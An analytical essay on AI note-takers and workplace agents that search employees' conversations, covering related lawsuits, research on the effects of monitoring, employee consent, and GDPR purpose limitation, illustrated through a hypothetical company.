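Some employers also want more of the conversation in writing. Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). At the software company Zapier, chief executive Wade Foster tracks how much of his leadership team's messaging is in public channels, and has made it something of an internal competition. UC Today's *Why Employers Want Your Slack DMs Where AI Can See Them*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, gives his own share as 79% and his marketing chief's as 98%. Foster considers 80% a realistic target for most leaders. Zapier also records internal meetings and posts the notes in Slack, so a spoken remark can become a written record that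 agents search.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *Everything Is Recorded Now* that an AI system should learn how a company works as a new employee does, by sitting in on meetings, because people discuss the unwritten rules and odd cases there. Peregian Digital Hub quotes the essay's prediction that people will soon "assume you're being recorded unless a meeting is explicitly designated otherwise".

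### What participants are told

Participants learn different things about a transcription depending on the product and its settings. According to the law firm MoFo, they may see a notice or an indicator on the screen, and some products let anyone pause the transcription while others let only the host or subscriber do so.

In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), Justin Brewer objects that Otter trains its models on what people say in meetings and keeps their personal information for as long as its own purposes require. Brewer had no Otter account, but in February 2025 he joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter's Notetaker. He alleges that Notetaker asks the host for permission if the host isn't a customer, but asks nobody else. If the host is a customer who has linked a meeting account to Otter, Notetaker may join without anyone's agreement. Otter can email participants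 before a meeting, but only if the customer turns that setting on.

Granola's software captures sound from the user's computer without appearing in the meeting, and the user decides whether to turn on a notice for everyone else, according to the lawsuit described in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026).

The Ethics Centre's *Should Your AI Notetaker Be in the Room?* says participants should know about the recording, understand how others will use and store it, and be confident that they can opt out. Understanding later use is a hard condition to meet for old transcripts. If Pellworth began transcribing meetings three years ago and connected the agent this spring, nobody could have told the designer about the agent when she spoke. A banner announcing a transcription usually doesn't state who will be able to search it later.

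### The lawsuits over AI note-takers

Brewer sued Otter in a federal court in California on 15 August 2025, on behalf of people without Otter accounts whom it had recorded. Later that month, another plaintiff accused Otter of collecting voiceprints without consent and without a published policy on when it destroys them (Law360, *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc*, 2025). The court has since combined the suits.

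Otter argued that it only provides a service for whoever uses it in the meeting, so it isn't a third party listening in. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main claims to proceed. According to the law firm Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she found it plausible that Otter kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, which could make it a third-party eavesdropper under California law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she also found the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their conversations.

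The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. She also found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The ruling decided only which claims may go forward, not whether Otter broke the law.

The July 2026 suit against Granola faces an additional difficulty because federal wiretap law generally permits a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, and the Granola user has agreed. The plaintiff relies on an exception for recordings made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, but Barnes & Thornburg doubts that this will save the federal claim. California law is stricter and requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

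*Thele v. Google* is closer to the case of an agent that searches stored conversations. The plaintiffs object that Google turned on Gemini, its AI system, by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. In July 2026, the court dismissed their complaint because they hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. Employees would find it hard to prove what a workplace agent had accessed, since they rarely learn which of their old messages it has read.

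These lawsuits are already changing behaviour. Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report cited in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). But the suits concern what the software's suppliers do. If everyone at Pellworth had agreed to the transcription, and the supplier had used the transcript for nothing else, most of these legal objections would disappear, but the new team leader would still read about the quarrel.

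### Whether people speak less freely

Mathijs De Vaan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has talked to employees whose companies want fewer of their messages to be private. He agrees that private messages contain important information, but told the Wall Street Journal that people may stop being candid in chat once they know AI could read it. Many consultants say the same of recorded meetings. Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* quotes one who finds that people are "on guard" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) argues that participants may hold back ideas and criticisms that a recording would tie to their names. None of these accounts includes a measurement of how much candor changes.

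*AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automatic minutes in automotive engineering, includes one of the few surveys with numbers. Respondents rated whether they would agree to recording if the software deleted the recording after writing the minutes and nobody used it for anything else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 replies averaged 1.59, with a median of 1. When asked what counted against recording, 12 people mentioned personal or confidential data, four said that it inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas, and four feared misuse of recordings outside their intended setting.

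Most of these engineers accepted recording without retention, so their answers don't show that they would accept a transcript colleagues can search for years. The minutes would also outlast the recording. The survey measured what people said they would accept, which may differ from how they would behave in a recorded meeting.

Some evidence points the other way. Read AI, which sells a note-taker, analysed 159,870 meetings and found that women contributed about 9% more than men when the software was present. The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* contrasts this with other studies, in which women spoke 25% less than men. But those studies covered different meetings, and companies that choose a note-taker may differ from those that don't. How much people talk is also a poor measure of candour, since they can talk for longer without saying anything risky. Still, a record could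 embolden some people, such as those whose ideas others tend to claim as their own.

The evidence that recording reduces candour is therefore thin, though the effect is plausible. Confluence's writers, who leave AI note-takers off unless everyone agrees that a conversation needs one, describe the research on transcription as only emerging. A better test would randomly assign similar meetings to be transcribed or not, then survey participants anonymously about what they left unsaid. It would also need to vary how long the company kept the transcripts and who could search them, to show whether people mind being recorded or worry about what might happen to the recording years later.

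### Keeping records and letting talk expire

The strongest everyday reason to keep old conversations is that new people can learn from them. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, which covers how Slack's own teams work with agents, advises keeping channels public unless there is a specific reason not to, so that newcomers have a history to read instead of an empty inbox. If Pellworth had deleted all chat after a year, the agent couldn't have told the new employee why the company dropped the supplier.

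An employer could try to keep decisions and delete the conversations around them. This works when someone writes down the decision and the reasons for it. Often nobody does, and the reason appears only in a complaint or a joke that looked worthless at the time. The argument for keeping records of meetings, where people explain how they handle unusual situations, is strongest in these cases, even when an investor makes it.

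Long retention also protects people from abuses of power. An employee who reports harassment a year later may find her best evidence in casual messages, and automatic deletion would help whoever harassed her. It would also help a manager who denies having told staff to hide a safety problem. United States law generally requires a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant records, even those it would normally delete.

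But keeping everything also carries risks. The software developer Pike writes in *The Rise of Transparency* that access to every old document is occasionally useful but a growing source of leaks and legal liability. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over stored transcripts, including remarks that no one connected to the dispute until a search turned them up. In *The Room That Keeps Taking Notes*, codeplusconduct points out that a transcript for absent colleagues, a summary and a searchable archive can each seem sensible, but together they lead people to treat every sentence as possible evidence.

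Legal duties and the need to investigate wrongdoing are good reasons to keep old conversations, but they don't require every employee's agent to be able to search them. An investigator can get access for a particular complaint, and a lawyer for a particular case. Only passing on knowledge depends on everyday search, and for that people mostly need to know about decisions and methods, and rarely about who was angry with whom.

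Pellworth could therefore move the transcript of the planning meeting to a closed archive after 90 days and keep a short note of what the team decided about the release. The new team leader would learn why the date moved. If the engineer later complained of bullying, an investigator could still read the designer's exact words. The drawback is that the agent wouldn't warn the team leader if the engineer and designer still couldn't work together. She would have to ask them, and they could tell her about the lunch.

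## When a search becomes monitoring of employees

The new team leader learned of the quarrel by accident, because she had asked about her team as a whole. A manager could use the same agent to find out about one employee, for instance by asking for everything the engineer has written about finding her work difficult. This is a person-directed query, meaning a question about a particular employee's conduct, health, opinions or performance.

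Monitoring means collecting or using information about employees in order to observe, assess or control them. A manager who searches the engineer's messages to assess her is monitoring her, even though Pellworth didn't store them for that purpose. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that electronic systems can gather data continuously "with little concern for its ultimate purpose". A chat archive is an extreme example, since nobody set it up to monitor anyone.

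| Activity | Example at Pellworth | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | "Why did we drop the supplier?" | To learn something about the company's work |
| Security audit | "Which accounts opened the payroll folder last night?" | To find out whether anyone misused their access |
| Supervision | A manager reads the code an engineer submitted this week and discusses it with her | To keep current work on track |
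| Monitoring by search | "What has she written about finding her work difficult?" | To judge an employee |

Supervision and security audits overlap with monitoring. Supervision is a mild form of monitoring that most people accept because they know about it and can respond to it. A security audit becomes a less welcome form if the security team gives its log to a manager who wants to know how early an employee leaves work.

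### Four signs of monitoring

A search is more likely to be monitoring if it targets a particular person, is used to evaluate that person, happens without their knowledge, or is repeated. These features roughly match the characteristics Ravid and colleagues use to classify electronic monitoring, which are its purpose, its timing, how much employees know about it, and how invasive it is. Invasiveness depends partly on whether the data describe individuals or groups.

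A search about a named employee isn't necessarily monitoring. Asking when a colleague is back from holiday, for example, is harmless. But a question can raise concerns even if it names no one. If a manager asks who has been discussing pay, the answer is a list of names. An employer therefore has to consider who appears in the answer as well as who appears in the question.

A search that targets an employee becomes monitoring when its purpose is to evaluate them. A manager who reads an engineer's messages to help her with a testing tool is supervising her, but he is monitoring her if he reads them to decide on her promotion.

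Monitoring can be done openly, though secrecy makes it worse. Call-centre supervisors who score calls are monitoring the staff even if everyone knows the scoring system.

How often someone runs a search is a poor sign of monitoring when an agent does the searching, because a single search of an archive can reveal as much as months of watching. Suppose the engineer writes 20 messages each working day, which adds up to 3,400 over eight months, or about 170 working days. At ten seconds each, her manager would need more than nine hours to read them, and he would surely notice that he was doing something odd. The agent can search all of them in response to one question. An employer should therefore look at how many records about a person a search covers, and over what period, rather than how often someone runs it.

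### The promotion case

The manager in the promotion case names the engineer and will use what he finds to evaluate her, so his search is monitoring. She knows that a review is coming, and he would probably tell her how he prepared if she asked, so the search isn't exactly secret. But she doesn't know that the agent has searched eight months of her messages. He may not know either, because he asked only for material and the agent chose where to look.

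A search that counts as monitoring can still be acceptable, since the purpose of a promotion review is to assess someone. A manager who relies on memory may also favour recent work and the people he sees most. If the agent finds a difficult repair that the engineer made in January and the manager had forgotten, the review becomes fairer.

Her request for help is much weaker evidence. Suppose two engineers each get stuck ten times in a year. One asks for help in an open channel eight times, while the other does so twice and asks friends in private the rest of the time. The agent will find eight difficulties for the first engineer and two for the second. The manager may take this for a difference in skill, when the engineers differ only in how openly they ask. Her request also doesn't show what happened later, and by the time of the review she may be teaching the testing tool to others.

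Weeks of trouble with a standard tool may be relevant to whether the engineer should take on a senior job. But if the trouble continued, it should have affected her work, which the manager can assess directly. If it didn't affect her work, it is hard to see why it should count against her. Leaving requests for help out of the review therefore loses little useful evidence, and it removes a reason for engineers to stop asking for help. The manager could have the agent look only for finished work, and show the engineer what it found before he decides.

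### What monitoring does to employees

Researchers have studied employees' reactions to electronic monitoring since the 1980s. Two groups have pooled many of these studies in meta-analyses to estimate average effects. Ravid and colleagues used 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 233 separate results from 70 samples. Both groups express effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

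| Outcome of monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Overall performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Sense of invaded privacy | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | – |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

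The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The figures in the first column come from a 2020 preliminary version of the paper and differ from those in the published version. Ravid and colleagues also corrected the first-column figures for measurement error, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

Both analyses link monitoring to more stress, though the effect is small. If a company monitored half its employees, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect can matter when people are monitored for hours a day over many years.

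Neither analysis found that monitoring had a clear effect on overall performance, though improving performance is the usual reason for monitoring people. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive link (0.11) with task performance, meaning how well people do their assigned tasks. The analyses may disagree partly because they included different studies. Ravid and colleagues found the largest link with task performance, 0.20, when monitoring was for administrative or safety purposes. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand washing in hospitals because it is a single, well-defined behaviour and most jobs involve many.

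Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was less bearable when employees got feedback from it, contrary to what one might expect. In studies with feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. The comparison is weak because these figures come from only two and four samples, respectively, and most of the samples without feedback came from laboratories.

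Monitoring is correlated with rule-breaking as well as with stress. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in the title of their article, *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. Thiel told BRINK News that he had found a strong correlation between monitoring and deviance, which ranges from turning up late to theft and sabotage, and he linked the correlation to employees' loss of agency. The average correlation in the table is much weaker, at 0.09. It comes from 11 samples, only one of which was a laboratory study, so some of the correlation could arise because employers monitor more closely where staff already break rules.

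### Why laboratories and workplaces disagree

Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10), but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces (with an interval from 0.10 to 0.23).

They suspect that laboratory experiments underestimate the effect because little is at stake. Nobody's pay or job depended on the result in two experiments they mention, one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and another in which students made paper aeroplanes.

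The workplace figure could also be too high. Almost all the workplace studies compared monitored employees with others, or asked people how much they were monitored, without randomly assigning anyone to be monitored. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and such work may be stressful even without monitoring. The true average is probably between the laboratory and workplace figures.

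Performance results conflict too. *The Invisible Eye*, which reports two field studies, found better call quality where employers assessed employees more often. This needn't contradict the meta-analyses, because how often an employer assesses people is a separate question from whether it monitors them at all. A call centre can also define a good call more easily than Pellworth can define a good conversation.

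### Curtains in a phone factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports the most useful experiment for judging open channels, which took place at a 14,000-person mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers had designed the factory floors so that they could see everything, because they believed visible work is easier to improve.

He first placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. They found operators hiding methods that worked better than the official ones. To get an improvement accepted, an operator would have needed data and time to explain it, so operators found it easier to use it when nobody was watching. One operator said that management then "sees what they want to see".

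Bernstein returned intending to test more openness. He asked the factory's engineers to hang a curtain between an experimental line and the ordinary line beside it, to keep the experimental lines from influencing the others. An operator remarked that the crew would be much more productive with curtains all the way round. Bernstein tested her idea instead, enclosing two lines for five months. He chose them at random from an average of 16 lines, each with a day and a night shift.

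Before the curtains went up, these crews made an average of 216 defect-free units an hour, and afterwards they made 240. The average on the other lines went from 219 to 218. After allowing for differences between lines, Bernstein estimated the gain at 14.5 to 16.7 units an hour, or about 7%.

People sometimes work harder just because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein thought this was unlikely to explain the gain here, because the night crews also improved, even though they believed the curtains were for the day shift. Operators credited the gain about equally to fixing small problems as they arose, trying out ideas before having to explain them to managers, and being interrupted less.

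The curtains blocked only outsiders' view of how the crew got its results. The factory's systems still recorded each line's output and defects every hour, and the people inside the curtains could see one another.

This helps reconcile Bernstein's findings with those of Shopify and Leonardi, who credit open conversations with helping people learn. People can learn from seeing their colleagues' attempts, but they hide their own from managers when they expect to be judged. A Pellworth channel that colleagues can search freely, but that managers can't use in reviews, would keep much of the benefit of both openness and privacy. It would also resemble the curtained lines more closely than a closed channel would.

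The experiment is limited because Bernstein enclosed only two lines in one factory, where an operator might repeat the same steps 2,400 times a shift. Engineers' work is less repetitive, which gives them more to experiment with but also makes it harder for a manager to judge them by output alone.

### Judged by software or by a person

An agent adds software that selects the evidence, which the factory didn't have. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants, on whether people react differently when an algorithm rather than a person watches and evaluates them. Participants recalled surveillance from their own lives, generated ideas, or imagined working in a call centre.

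Participants felt less autonomy in three of the experiments when an algorithm did the monitoring instead of a person, and criticized the surveillance more in three. They also performed worse in both experiments that involved generating ideas. In the call-centre experiment, telling participants that the monitoring was meant to help them develop, not to evaluate them, reduced both the loss of autonomy and their intention to resist.

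Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found almost the opposite in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. In five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology carried it out, because they worried less about negative judgment.

Participants in the two papers may have been reacting to different things. Raveendhran and Fast asked about tracking with no human observer, and people may experience such tracking as information for their own benefit. Schlund and Zitek's participants faced evaluation. Someone who doesn't mind a step counter may still object to an employer's algorithm scoring their ideas.

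The promotion case combines the less welcome part of each arrangement. The agent chooses which of the engineer's messages count, and her manager then judges her by them. She can't take comfort in having no human judge, and telling her that the monitoring is for her development, which helped in the call-centre experiment, would be untrue here. People may dislike this combination more than either part alone, but that is a guess because neither paper tested it.

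Missing context may matter as much as who is watching. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, in three waves. They argue that "decontextualization", the separation of data about people's work from the circumstances in which they did it, is a key reason why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, work around it or resist it. Crowdworkers often have no manager to explain themselves to. The engineer has one, but she can explain her message only if he tells her he has read it.

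### From tracking output to searching an archive

Most of this research concerns systems that track people's output as they work. Half the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. An archive differs because an employer can decide afterwards whom to examine and what to look for.

Call-centre staff usually know what the system measures and can focus on it, but the engineer couldn't know in March that a request for help would matter in November. Findings about performance targets and live feedback depend on employees knowing what counts while they work, so they mostly don't apply to AI agents that search conversations.

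The link with stress is more likely to apply to such searches. Ravid and colleagues' classification includes data that an employer stores and views later, and they found no significant difference in stress between this and continuous collection. But each group had so few studies that they could easily have missed a real difference. For the link to apply, employees would also have to know that their messages can be searched this way.

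Employees who don't know that an agent is searching their conversations will feel no extra stress and will keep writing as before. A survey would then show no harm, even if an engineer had lost her promotion because of the search. Under contextual integrity, the search can be a breach whether or not she learns of it. Studies of stress and satisfaction measure how monitoring feels, so they can miss other things that could be wrong with it.

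The concealment finding deserves the most attention because the factory operators hid good methods for reasons that office staff share. An employer could test for concealment directly by telling some teams, chosen at random, that managers may use agent searches in performance reviews, promising the others that they won't, and counting each group's requests for help in open channels over the next six months. The employer would have to keep that promise, and might prefer not to experiment with people's careers. Asking staff what they would do is easier but less reliable.

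### Software that analyses staff messages

Employers could analyse messages before they had AI agents. Compliance software scans email and chat for signs of problems such as insider trading or harassment, and refers possible matches to a reviewer. Other products look for patterns in how people work. Siegel and colleagues mention systems that show how much time employees spend in meetings and who influences others.

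These products mostly search for things that someone chose in advance. A compliance team may have to justify a new rule before scanning everyone's mail with it. An agent lets any manager think up a question and ask it about one employee within a minute, often without anyone else knowing. A compliance scan, however, reads everyone's messages, while managers may never ask an agent about most of the staff.

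Ravid and colleagues consider monitoring thoughts and feelings, such as by reading personal email, the most invasive, followed by tracking location and then measuring work. Messages can contain all three kinds of information, so a search for "who is behind on the release" may return a status update or a message in which an employee tells a friend they can't cope.

Few studies examine message monitoring on its own. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional commitment to the employer. Close monitoring included cameras, phone recording and checks on data entry as well as recorded chats, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reading messages. Students in part-time jobs may also have less to lose than people with careers at one firm.

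### Reports on employees' conversations with Claude

Employees' questions to an AI system can be as revealing as their messages to colleagues. According to *Les nouveaux rapports intelligents de Claude d'Anthropic signalent aux dirigeants*, Anthropic announced smart reports on 28 October 2026 to analyse how a team uses Claude. In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) presented them as a surveillance tool and doubted how well they would protect anonymity.

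Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes reports with a narrower purpose. They are meant to help an organization understand how its staff use Claude and plan its spending, and "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions". Only Enterprise customers can use them, and an owner of the organization's account has to turn them on.

An administrator, or a team leader with delegated access, chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and some questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts and writes a report that groups the sessions by type of work and lists their costs and common obstacles. Readers can open a group to see individual sessions, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary. If several people at Pellworth keep failing to get data from the same unconnected service, an administrator could see this in the report and fix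 it in minutes.

By default, each session shows "User" instead of a name. An owner can allow report readers to reveal names, and the software then logs each time they do. Anthropic also restricts certain topics, including health, union activity, harassment complaints, political and religious views, and feelings about a named person. Customers can't turn these restrictions off. Readers can't ask about these topics, and sessions about them count only towards totals, without summaries.

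The restrictions cover coworkers discussing pay, so a manager couldn't use a smart report to ask who at Pellworth has been comparing salaries. But they apply only to smart reports, so the company's search agent could still answer that question from the chat channel. They also depend on Claude recognizing a restricted topic, which may be hard when someone asks for help wording an awkward email and doesn't explain the situation.

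An employer that runs a report on a large team with names hidden is monitoring the group but not any one employee. If names are revealed, the report could become monitoring of an individual, and only the employer's own discipline would keep a manager from using it in a review. Anthropic's setup steps don't include telling the team. The 28-day limit doesn't prevent lasting observation either, because an organization can run up to ten reports a month during the trial period, enough to cover the whole year, though only from samples.

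Hiding names may not protect employees much in a small team. If only one person at Pellworth looks after the Norwegian ferry companies, a summary of a session about Norwegian timetables identifies her. *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes a separate Anthropic dashboard that shows administrators each user's usage and cost. Someone with access to both the session summaries and this dashboard could perhaps match an unusually expensive session to an employee with an unusually large bill.

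Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reports Anthropic's view that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. An employee who feels watched may stop asking Claude the basic questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Her employer would then get less value from Claude, and the next report would show fewer difficulties than the team has.

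## New purposes, employee consent and the law

A manager who uses an old request for help to decide on a promotion can defend the search with an argument that many employers would accept:

1. The company owns the systems on which its staff write messages.
2. The staff accepted a policy that lets the company read those messages.
3. Therefore the company may reuse the messages for any business purpose.

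The argument has some force. Companies need old messages to answer customers, settle disputes and investigate fraud, and they couldn't operate if they had to ask every author each time. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) argues that employers need focused monitoring to deal with staff who put them at risk. But a good reason for one use doesn't justify every other use, so the case for the other uses depends on the two premises.

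### Ownership and workplace rules

Pellworth owns its meeting rooms and may choose who books them, but few people would conclude from this that it may secretly record the people inside. Similarly, the sick employee's message is about him even though it is stored in Pellworth's account.

The leading European decision on employers reading employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers, and the company's rules banned personal use of its computers. The employer monitored the account and accused him of using it privately, which he denied. According to a press release from the court, the employer then showed him a 45-page transcript of about a week's messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him soon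 afterwards.

By eleven votes to six, the judges held that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. They accepted that employers may monitor messages, but said that an employer's instructions can't reduce private social life at work to zero. National courts now have to consider:

- whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring in advance
- how far it went, including whether the employer read the messages or only recorded who wrote to whom
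- whether the employer had legitimate reasons
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
- what safeguards the employee had

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017), concludes that a lawful policy and prior notice are not enough, because the employer's monitoring must also be proportionate. The court's judgment binds governments, so an employee would normally rely on it in a national court.

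The promotion case does poorly on two of these factors, because the agent reads the content of the engineer's messages and covers eight months of them. If Pellworth told its staff that the agent was for finding project information, the manager has also used the results for a different purpose.

### Whether employees can refuse

The second premise depends on what it means to accept a policy from the employer who pays your salary. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) explored this in six focus groups with 15 people from ten organizations. The researchers described an invented app, Amellio, that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their wellbeing. Using the app is voluntary, though managers encourage it.

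The groups discussed five conditions for meaningful consent, which should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Several participants described consent at work as "tacit" or "expected". Chowdhary and colleagues had suggested that workers could discuss their worries with a manager, but one participant compared this to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another had concerns that he couldn't explain to a manager without revealing that he was autistic. He also thought managers shouldn't know who had signed up, because knowing could change what seemed normal.

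One participant saw nothing coercive in Amellio if the company offered it to everyone instead of targeting an individual. Some thought enthusiasm was too much to expect, since people often accept a product as a tradeoff. Asking for consent more often might not help, because people tire of the requests, as they have of cookie banners.

The study is small, and most participants worked in technology and knew a lot about software or privacy. It identifies pressures that can make consent meaningless, but can't show how common they are. Amellio is more intrusive than a chat archive in that it collects data from the body, but less intrusive in that workers can decline it.

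Pellworth's policy meets few of the five conditions. An employee who won't accept it can't take the job, and she can't withdraw her consent for messages the agent has already indexed. If she signed before the company bought the agent, she didn't know what she was accepting. "Any business purpose" is hardly specific. She also can't consent on behalf of the colleagues she mentions in her messages.

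The policy is useful notice that someone may read the messages, but it is weak evidence that the engineer agreed to have her request for help used in a promotion review. An employer could fairly object that people accept their salaries and hours under the same unequal conditions, and those agreements still mean something. But a salary is a definite figure that an applicant can compare with other offers.

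Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers freely given consent unlikely for most uses of employees' data, so employers usually rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on staff.

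### What employees say they accept

If a signature doesn't show what staff accept, researchers can ask them. A general question, such as whether someone worries about privacy at work, doesn't specify who would receive the information or why. In a factorial vignette survey, people rate short invented situations whose details survey software varies at random.

*Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) used this method with 569 people, varying who received information and how the recipient used it. Both strongly affected whether a flow met people's expectations, even for information usually considered sensitive. An older method sorts people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", but these labels predicted little. On average, even the unconcerned rated the vignettes as not meeting their expectations.

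Vitak and Zimmer applied the method to monitoring in *Surveillance and the future of work*. In late 2020 they surveyed 645 Americans who had moved to working from home. Each vignette combined one of 14 types of data, 13 purposes, 6 recipients and 4 sets of terms, for 4,368 combinations in all. Each respondent rated 35 vignettes from 1 to 7, once for how appropriate the monitoring was and once for how much it would concern them.

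That makes about 22,600 vignettes, or roughly five readings of each combination. Five readings say little about any single combination, so the analysis estimates the effect of each detail across all of them. In simplified form:

rating = overall average + effect of the data type + effect of the purpose + effect of the recipient + effect of the terms + the person's own tendency + error

Respondents considered it less appropriate to collect the content of work chats than that of work emails, perhaps because chat is more informal. They also considered it less appropriate to collect data to help with promotion decisions than to check that staff follow workplace rules. Both results count against the search in the promotion case.

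But purpose mattered much less than the type of data. The F statistic, which compares the variation linked to a detail with the remaining variation, was 141 for data type, 14 for recipient and 6 for purpose. However, all 13 purposes involved an employer collecting data about its staff. None of the vignettes involved a colleague looking up how to fix a tool, so the survey didn't measure the larger change in purpose from helping a colleague to judging an employee. The results are therefore limited evidence that employers should worry mainly about what an agent retrieves.

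Respondents also preferred the data to go to their supervisor rather than their teammates. In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) described monitoring software to 886 employees, who felt more anxious about evaluation and accepted the software less when their leader could see the data than when only the employee could. The two results are compatible if people object to each additional recipient who has no clear need for the data.

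Employees respond more favorably when a survey names a benefit for them. In a survey by Qualtrics, a company that sells survey software, 43% of respondents said they would probably or definitely let their employer use their work messages and emails to find and fix problems with employees' experience at work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Those respondents weren't agreeing to the use of their messages in promotion reviews, and more than half of all respondents didn't agree to the use the survey described.

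Researchers have also started to use vignettes for AI. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people each judged 30 situations in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. None of these surveys described an agent that can search everyone's messages for any colleague who asks, but Pellworth could run its own survey about such an agent. The template might be "The agent shows [recipient] a message in which you [type of message], to help them [purpose]." Five recipients, four types of message and four purposes would give 80 combinations. If 100 employees each rated 20 of them anonymously, every combination would get about 25 ratings.

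### Purpose limitation in EU law

In the EU, the argument's conclusion fails even if both premises hold. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, information collected for one purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one. Employers must also collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", so they can't avoid the rule by writing "any business purpose" in their policies. Owning the archive doesn't exempt them, because the duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data.

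An employer that wants to reuse data without consent or a specific law that allows it has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists five factors for making this judgment. They apply to three of the searches at Pellworth roughly as follows.

| Factor | Why did we drop the supplier? | What has the engineer struggled with? | Who has been discussing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
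| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern the company's purchasing | Weak, since she wanted help and he wants to assess her | Almost none |
| Context of the original message | Colleagues expect others to look such things up | She was writing to people who could help | Employees were talking among themselves about what their employer pays |
| Nature of the data | Mostly facts about a business | Personal, but without special protection | Personal, with special protection if it reveals union membership |
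| Consequences | Few for anyone | She could lose a promotion | They could lose a raise or stop talking |
| Safeguards | Few needed | He could show her the material first | The agent could withhold names |

The supplier search is very likely compatible, but the pay search very likely isn't. The promotion search is harder to judge. A court might accept it if Pellworth had clearly told staff, before they wrote their messages, that reviews could draw on open channels.

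This test is close to contextual integrity. Under its preamble, employers should consider what people reasonably expect given their relationship with whoever holds the data. The test also covers how the employer will use the data, which the theory's five parameters leave out.

Employees can enforce the rule only if they learn about the search. The GDPR lets them ask what data an employer holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. It also covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

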